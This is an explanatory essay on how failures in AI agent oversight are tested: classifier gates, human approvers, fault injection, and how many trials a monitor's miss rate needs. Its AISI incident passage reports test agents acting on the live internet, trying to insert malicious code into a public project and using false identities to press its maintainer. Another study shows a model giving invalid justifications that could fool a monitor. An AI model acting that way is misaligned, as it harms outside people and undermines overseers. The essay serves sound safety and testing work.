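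Uber had already removed other checks. It disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and in the autumn before the crash it cut the crew from two operators to one. Managers could review video from inside the cars but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

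The operator was supposed to cover the system's failures, but the system's alert came too late for the operator to respond, and long stretches of uneventful driving had made it easy to stop watching. A person who approves commands has a large advantage over that operator because the commands don't run until that person decides. A person who only watches an agent and can interrupt it is in a position much more like the operator's.

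### Failing closed, failing open and calling a person

When a check stops working, the gate can block actions, let them through or refer them to a person. In an invented example, a classifier is down for an hour while agents propose 200 commands, one of them dangerous. The person in the table refuses 14% of dangerous commands, about the same share as Anthropic's testers, and takes ten seconds per prompt.

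| Response | Chance that the dangerous command runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 0% during the outage | 199 harmless commands wait, some for an hour |
| Fail open | 100% | No delay |
| Ask a person | 86% | About 33 minutes of the person's time |

With this approver, asking a person is much closer to failing open than to failing closed, and it uses up half an hour of work. A more attentive approver would change the comparison, but nobody should record "falls back to human review" as a safe response without knowing how much that review catches.

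A check that fails closed needs to be reliable as well as strict, because its outages can cause harm that the table leaves out. Blocking the next step can do damage if an agent is halfway through moving a database. Developers who lose an hour of work to an outage may also turn off the check for good, which leaves them with no protection.

Designers can reduce the disruption from a failed check by limiting what depends on it. In Claude Code, edits to project files can continue when the classifier is down because Anthropic exempts them from it. The reason for the exemption is that version control lets the user review the edits later. People can also return to an earlier state if it still exists, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

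Claude Code blocks an action if the server returns no verdict on it. If the server doesn't review the session at all, the software on the user's machine sends requests to a classifier itself. If the usual classifier model is unavailable, another model takes over, which Anthropic says is normally the one the agent runs on. The check then continues and may be just as accurate, but an agent and monitor that run on the same model are more likely to miss the same things.

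When auto mode is unavailable and the system starts in manual mode instead, the user's broad permission rules apply again, according to Anthropic. If the user has allowed every Python command in advance, those commands run without further approval, even though control has passed to a person.

### Claude Code's return to manual approval

Claude Code also turns to the user when the classifier is working but has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic calls this a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. It also lets the user step in when the classifier blocks actions by mistake.

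Unrelated false alarms will almost never trigger the three-block limit. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. But false alarms tend to repeat, because a blocked agent looks for another route to the same goal, and a classifier that misread the user's consent once will probably misread it again. Three blocks in a row therefore usually mean that the agent keeps overstepping or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

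The user is the right person to settle a misunderstanding about consent, because only they know what they meant by "clean up old branches", but they are much worse at judging what a complicated command will do. Anthropic's testers refused only 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, so the rule may hand control to the less reliable judge when danger is unusually likely.

The table shows the chance that a dangerous command eventually runs if an agent proposes it up to three times and the classifier blocks 89% of such commands. In one column, the classifier gives the same verdict each time, while in the other, each attempt has an independent 89% chance of being blocked.

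| Response after three blocks | Same verdict each time | Independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | 11% | 30% |
| Ask a person who refuses 14.6% | 87% | 90% |
| Ask a person who refuses half | 56% | 65% |
| Ask a person who refuses 90% | 20% | 37% |

The real figures probably lie between the columns, because an agent that tries again usually changes something. Some limit on attempts is necessary, because with independent verdicts and no limit, an agent that made ten attempts would get the command through 69% of the time. Even so, ending the session is safer than asking any of these people, and Claude Code ends it when no person is present.

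A person who knows about the blocks should do better than the testers, perhaps about as well as the people in Yan's experiment, who blocked about 60% of overreaching actions. Anthropic's experiment did not test what people do after a series of blocks, so the true rate could be far from either group's.

The user may also have learned from earlier false alarms to side with the agent. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones at the rates Anthropic measured. A user who looked into those blocks would find that the agent was usually right. Siding with the agent could therefore be reasonable after a single block, but it could be a mistake after three in a row.

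According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, approving the action returns the session to auto mode. This makes a hasty approval more consequential, but it also means the stronger check applies again to the next command. Leaving the user in manual mode for the rest of a long session would probably be worse.

A better prompt could show the user all three blocked commands beside the original request, with the classifier's reasons, and ask whether the user meant to allow those commands. If the user isn't sure, the session could switch to Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent can investigate and propose changes but normally can't edit the project's files. The user would then have time to find out who owns the branches.

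### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 several checks were missing at once, and people outside the responsible organisation prevented the worst outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had agents attempt a simulated hacking exercise. It gave them open internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

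According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm and cautions that it saw only a few events, under conditions that differ from ordinary use.

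SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student with no official role in the project helped the maintainer. The student warned that the code was malicious but began to doubt this when two accounts, both belonging to the agent, argued otherwise. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with the help of Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. Reading the discussion more carefully would not have settled the question, because the agent was writing most of the opposing arguments.

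AISI credits the success to human judgement and good security practice, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". That caution is right, because a different volunteer might have accepted the second account's reassurance, and on another project perhaps nobody would have looked.

AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity only on the fourth day, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI then contained it within about an hour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation, since trust in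 alignment training made another safeguard seem unnecessary.

The incident also shows the limits of an organisation's control. AISI could shut down its own agents, but it needed help from the software platform GitHub to remove what they had left behind, and it depended on strangers to reject the code.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI reports that it has tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and that it can now resume most of its evaluation work.

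The new monitors will have to work even when agents give bad reasons for what they do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduced the situation in simulations. Mythos 5's written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning might accept that the targets are imaginary. That risk is smaller for a monitor that sees only that the agent is about to send code to a stranger's project.

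## How can the failure of a single part be tested?

AISI discovered only on the fourth day of its incident that nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation. A rehearsal could have exposed that gap before any agent reached a stranger's project. In *fault injection*, engineers cause a fault on purpose and observe how the rest of the system responds. *Chaos engineering*, which began at Netflix, applies this method to live services, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) used it on AI agents. A team that tests the branch clean-up should use a copy of the repository, where deletions do no harm.

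### Listing what can go wrong

Reid and colleagues define a *failure mode* as the specific mechanism through which a system can fail. A risk also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Before running any test, the team lists each part's failure modes and the response it wants to each, because almost any outcome can look acceptable in hindsight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also pairs faults with responses. For example, if an agent crashes, the coordinating software should give its task to another agent. A list for the coding agent might look like this.

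| Part | Fault to cause | Harm if nothing else responds | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Proposes to delete colleagues' branches | The team loses work | The monitor blocks the command |
| Monitor | Returns no verdict, or approves everything | Commands wait, or run unchecked | The gate holds commands, or the approver refuses the bad ones |
| Approver | Doesn't reply, or approves out of habit | Work stops, or a bad command runs | The session ends safely, or a saved copy restores the branches |
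| Gate | Runs a command without consent | The other checks no longer matter | The server refuses to delete protected branches |
| Satisfaction signal | Complaints arrive late or not at all | Training rewards bad deletions | A test that ignores ratings catches the change before release |

Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible failure of an agent, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. The list will therefore have gaps, and real incidents are probably the best source of new rows.

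### Silencing one part

The simplest test is to shut down the classifier's server while the agent proposes the deletion. Claude Code should then deny the command, but a team can't be sure that its own settings and scripts preserve that behaviour until it runs the test. The team can also withhold an escalation from the developer, as if the developer were away, and check whether the command stays blocked.

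Brief outages should be tested separately. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults in the tools that agents use, and bases them on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. Somebody will notice a classifier that is down all day, but one that drops every tenth request may only cause retries and go unnoticed. A badly written gate could then treat a second timeout as permission.

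The team also has to confirm that the fault occurred, because otherwise it might credit the system with handling a fault that never happened. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 tests on systems of AI agents that exchange messages. They checked whether each planned fault had reached its target, and set aside the runs that ended too early for it to do so. They also put runs without faults through the same test software, so that the software couldn't explain any difference between the faulty and healthy runs.

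Silencing a part shows whether the gate fails open or closed, but it doesn't test the more awkward case in which a part answers promptly but wrongly.

### Making one part give wrong answers

For that case, the team can replace the classifier with a stand-in that approves everything, then count how many of 100 dangerous commands the other parts stop. A subtler stand-in would behave normally except when a command deletes many branches at once.

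In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty at a time in six systems of AI agents, which wrote code, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to notice, or put errors directly into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences.

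Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent compares several answers. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk to one another as equals, and by 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent hands its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the exact sizes are uncertain. With only two systems of each type, other differences between the systems could also explain part of the ranking.

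Zhou and colleagues got a different ranking. Their agents worked normally, but messages between them disappeared, arrived late or lost some of their content. Flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to a second route by which evidence could reach the agents that needed it. Whether a system has such a route seems a better guide for a designer than the name of its structure. In the branch example, a developer who can look up the server's own record has a second route when the agent's list is wrong.

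Of these failures, 20.7% of those with complete detection records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share rose to 76.2% when a message had lost part of its content. For example, a list of branches can look complete even when it is missing the names of the people who last changed them.

The choice of planted error affects the result. Huang and colleagues found that agents coped better with broken syntax than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. Obvious errors sometimes improved a system's results, because another agent asked for a correction and the first agent fixed older mistakes along with the planted one. A team that plants only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how well its checks work.

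They also tried adding an agent that inspected every message and telling all agents to challenge one another's work. In one linear system, a faulty agent cut the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together brought it back to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This is encouraging, but the systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the result depends on the inspector working. Tests of a system with an added inspector should therefore include making the inspector fail.

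### Planting commands for the approver

A team can't rewrite a developer's instructions, but it can test the developer by showing them a request that a careful person would refuse and blocking the command whatever they answer. Anthropic did this in its study of 1,053 testers by changing only the text of a prompt.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks regularly run tests with planted mistakes. Their working draft sorts AI agents into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and a person takes over on request. They argue that an agent's tier should depend on its approval log. If people approve by reflex, the agent is working with the autonomy of the higher tier, even if the settings still require approval.

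Besides planting mistakes, the team would look at how long reviewers take to approve a proposal, how often they edit or reject one, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It would also check whether the screen names the particular resource and the consequence. Several of these signs are as ambiguous as a high approval rate. Two seconds is too short to read a command that names 14 branches, but two minutes may mean that the developer was away from the screen. Planted mistakes are more informative because the team knows the right answer.

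The same ambiguity affects studies of code review. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 people who reviewed code from GitHub's Copilot, and by 3.8 points among 95 who reviewed code from another agent, Devin. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found no such trend for human-written code in the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have stopped looking closely at the agents' code, or learned, correctly, that it was usually fine. Planted mistakes can help separate these explanations, because a reviewer whose trust is well founded should still reject an obviously bad change.

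*Habituation at the Gate* also suggests reviewing long runs of approvals by one person. This takes little effort, but if 97% of requests deserve approval, a perfect reviewer will approve a given 50 in a row about 22% of the time. A long run is therefore poor grounds for accusing the reviewer, though it is a reason to plant a test.

Planted commands need to be rare, or the developer will expect them and read more closely than usual. They also need to be subtle, because crude ones test only whether the developer is paying attention, not whether they check whose branches the pattern matches. The mechanism that blocks these commands needs to be tested first, because a planted command must never run, even if the developer approves it. Hsu and colleagues also want workers protected from punitive use of the results. They leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in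 real work.

It also helps to record what people do before they decide. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who missed hidden defects often ran generic checks that could not have exposed them, or saw evidence of them and misread it. Since these programmers were already trying, a clearer display might help them more than a reminder to pay attention.

### Corrupting or delaying the ratings

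The published experiments described here break agents, messages and tools rather than users' ratings. A team could adapt the method by training two copies of a small model, one on the real ratings and one on ratings with a deliberate fault. The team would then give both copies the same ambiguous requests and count how often each sends back a question before deleting anything. The test should not expose real users to either copy.

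The kind of fault matters as much as its size. In an invented example, 80% of good clean-ups and 60% of bad ones get a thumbs-up, the rest get a thumbs-down, and a bug flips one rating in ten at random. The thumbs-up rates become 74% and 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but good clean-ups still get a thumbs-up more often.

Now suppose the system discards ratings that arrive more than a day late. Developers often don't learn that a branch is missing until a colleague tells them, so three quarters of the complaints about bad clean-ups come too late. For every 100 bad sessions, 60 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs remain, so 86% of the remaining ratings are positive. If the good sessions lose no ratings, the bad sessions now score higher than the good ones, and training would favour them. A team that tested only random errors would miss this and conclude its ratings were robust.

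This test can reveal how large a fault has to be before the model's behaviour changes, and whether anybody notices the fault in the data. It can easily miss effects that build up slowly over many versions, and it leaves out biases that nobody thought to simulate.

### Measuring the response

A monitor can correctly raise an alarm and still fail to prevent the harm, so measuring its catch rate and false alarms is not enough. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, would also measure the quality of the intervention, how long it takes, how much mental effort it demands and how well the system recovers.

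*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) divides the period after an error into stages that a test can time. Someone has to notice the error while the action can still be stopped, the attempt to stop it has to restore human control, and the people affected need a way to undo the damage. If a deletion finishes in one second and the developer presses stop after three, the developer has detected the problem too late to prevent the deletion.

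Escalations need more detailed timing. Hsu and colleagues distinguish the time until a person acknowledges a request from the time until that person is competently in control, and they also record what the agent does in between. A developer may click on the alert within ten seconds but need ten minutes to work out which branches are at risk.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured the quality of interventions in a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. Before every irreversible action, a supervising model could let the agent proceed or substitute a different action, but it could intervene only once per run. Canale and Soulis then restored the office to the moment before the intervention and let the agent finish from there, five times with the substituted action and five times with the original one. They subtracted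 the success rate with the original action from the rate with the substitute, so that the supervisor got no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway.

| Supervising model | Stepped in on failing runs | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms on good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
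| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but their interventions raised the success rate by less than half. GPT-6.1 Sol usually told the agent to read something, often early in the run, which left the agent free to make its mistake later. A gate that only blocks actions would be better at preventing a single deletion, but it would not finish the clean-up. The results cover only AI supervisors and honest mistakes, so they can't show how well people would intervene, or how well anyone would handle an agent that hides what it is doing.

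Reviewers' speed can also be a misleading measure of oversight. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A team that measured only how fast its reviewers worked and whether they liked the display would have concluded that it worked.

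The results should also include the human effort required. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Finding the part that failed

A team that injects a fault knows what went wrong first, but after a real incident it has only the logs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work out from logs what caused a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of AI agents. Three experts labelled the *decisive error* in each, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours labelling and was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

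GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, accuracy on the step was close to zero. The models were more useful across many failures. In one system, every method identified the agent that caused the most failures, which may be enough to decide what to repair first.

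In newer work, models still struggle to locate the source of a failure. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested models on 275 records of runs from five systems, covering ten types of fault. The models identified the faulty component at most 31% of the time, and both the component and the type of fault at most 22% of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still found much lower accuracy in identifying the faulty step than in identifying the faulty agent.

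One difficulty is that a failure can have several causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that looking for a single correct label is often a mistake. In the branch example, the agent misread the request, the classifier let the command pass and the developer approved it. Correcting any one of these mistakes would have saved the branches. Zhang and colleagues' definition attributes the failure to the agent's mistake because it came first, but a team that wants to improve its oversight should care more about the two checks that missed it.

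Replaying the run with a correction avoids the argument about labels, because any correction that works counts. When Canale and Soulis gave models a complete failed run and asked for one correction, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, the weakest live supervisor, raised it by 45.2 points. It was the only one of four models with a clear gap between explaining failures and preventing them, but even one such case is reason not to choose a live monitor by how well it analyses old incidents.

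Teams that can't restore an earlier state can compare a faulty run with a healthy one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that records matching pairs of such runs, though a person still has to look for the differences.

### Apollo Research's retest of the Claude Code classifier

After a team fixes the faults it has found, it needs new cases to test whether the fix works more widely. In a two-week pilot in 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that Apollo shared successful attacks and recommended improvements. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version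 on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic.

On the held-out attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure could overstate the improvement, because Anthropic had worked on the shared attacks. But if the old classifier also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 8% of them, so the improvement does not seem to come only from the attacks Anthropic saw.

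Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. A miss rate depends on the mix of cases. For example, a classifier that misses 2% of obvious dangers and 30% of subtle ones (invented figures) will miss 16% of a set in which half the dangers are subtle, but about 5% of a set in which one-tenth are.

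Ordinary use may be no easier for the classifier than an attack designed to steal data. An earlier version missed 17% of real cases of overstepping, mostly because it misjudged the user's consent. Such an attack may not test that judgment at all.

A miss rate also doesn't measure how often harm occurs. A classifier that misses 7% of dangerous actions lets through seven in every million actions if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and 700 if one in 100 is. Anthropic's account gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, so a reader can't tell whether the improvement led to more interruptions for developers.

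A held-out set also stops being held out once a developer learns which of its cases got through and fixes those failures, so the next test needs a new set.

### How many trials are enough?

A new monitor that stops all of the first 50 dangerous commands in a test may still miss 5% of such commands. A monitor with that miss rate would stop all 50 about 8% of the time.

If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Fifty trials without a miss therefore put the limit at about 6%, and it takes 299 such trials to show that the miss rate is below 1%.

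After a single miss, the team would need many more trials to support the same claim, about 470 in total, and after two misses about 630. It should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the monitor seem better than it is.

These numbers are hard to reach when testing people. If one approval prompt in 50 is a planted test, 300 tests require 15,000 prompts. Pooling results from many developers would be faster, but the average could hide a few who approve everything.

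Repeating a test scenario provides less information than running a new one. In another evaluation that Anthropic reports, the company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude models in auto mode by hiding hostile instructions in material the agent reads. All 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate of such attacks would probably be below 0.4%. But the evaluators had run 72 scenarios ten times each. If every scenario always ends the same way, the evaluation contains only 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%.

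Even a large test can miss a defect if its pass mark is too loose. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a new version of an agent's routine if it performs no more than five percentage points worse than the old one. The paper also reports a defect that affected 2.6% of requests, which would pass under this rule however many trials the team ran.

Test results also go out of date. In a coding-agent example from Hsu and colleagues, the evidence is valid for one month, or until the model, the tools or the controls change. A team can feasibly test a classifier with 300 dangerous commands every month, but it will probably have to accept a wider margin of error for a human approver.

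### Pairs of faults and common causes

The coding system has five parts, so breaking each one separately takes five tests, and breaking them in pairs takes ten more. If each part can fail by going silent, answering wrongly or answering late, there are 15 single faults and 90 pairs. At 300 trials per pair, the pairs alone would need 27,000.

A team can start with pairs in which one part is meant to cover for the other. A silent classifier and a developer who approves by habit are a good first pair, because Claude Code prompts the user for approval when auto mode is unavailable at the start of a session. If the team tests the silent classifier alone, the failure may look harmless because an attentive engineer happens to answer the prompts that day.

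Random combinations of faults are a poor substitute for deliberately chosen ones. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tests systems with several faults at once, including crashed agents, altered instructions and corrupted messages, and draws each type of fault independently for each agent. This is a useful test of faults that coincide by chance, but independent draws will rarely reproduce the combinations that a common cause would produce.

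Single-fault tests cannot find common causes of failure, because they keep every other part working. To find one, the team has to break something that several parts share, such as a login service, a model or a data source. He and Yu's structural cut can help the team choose what to break, because it identifies single faults that could produce every approval an action needs.

In the branch example, the team could give the agent, the classifier and the developer the same outdated list, which shows a colleague's active branch as merged and abandoned. The agent proposes to delete the branch, the classifier finds that the request covers it, and the developer checks the list and agrees. If only one of the three had received the outdated list, either of the others might have caught the mistake.
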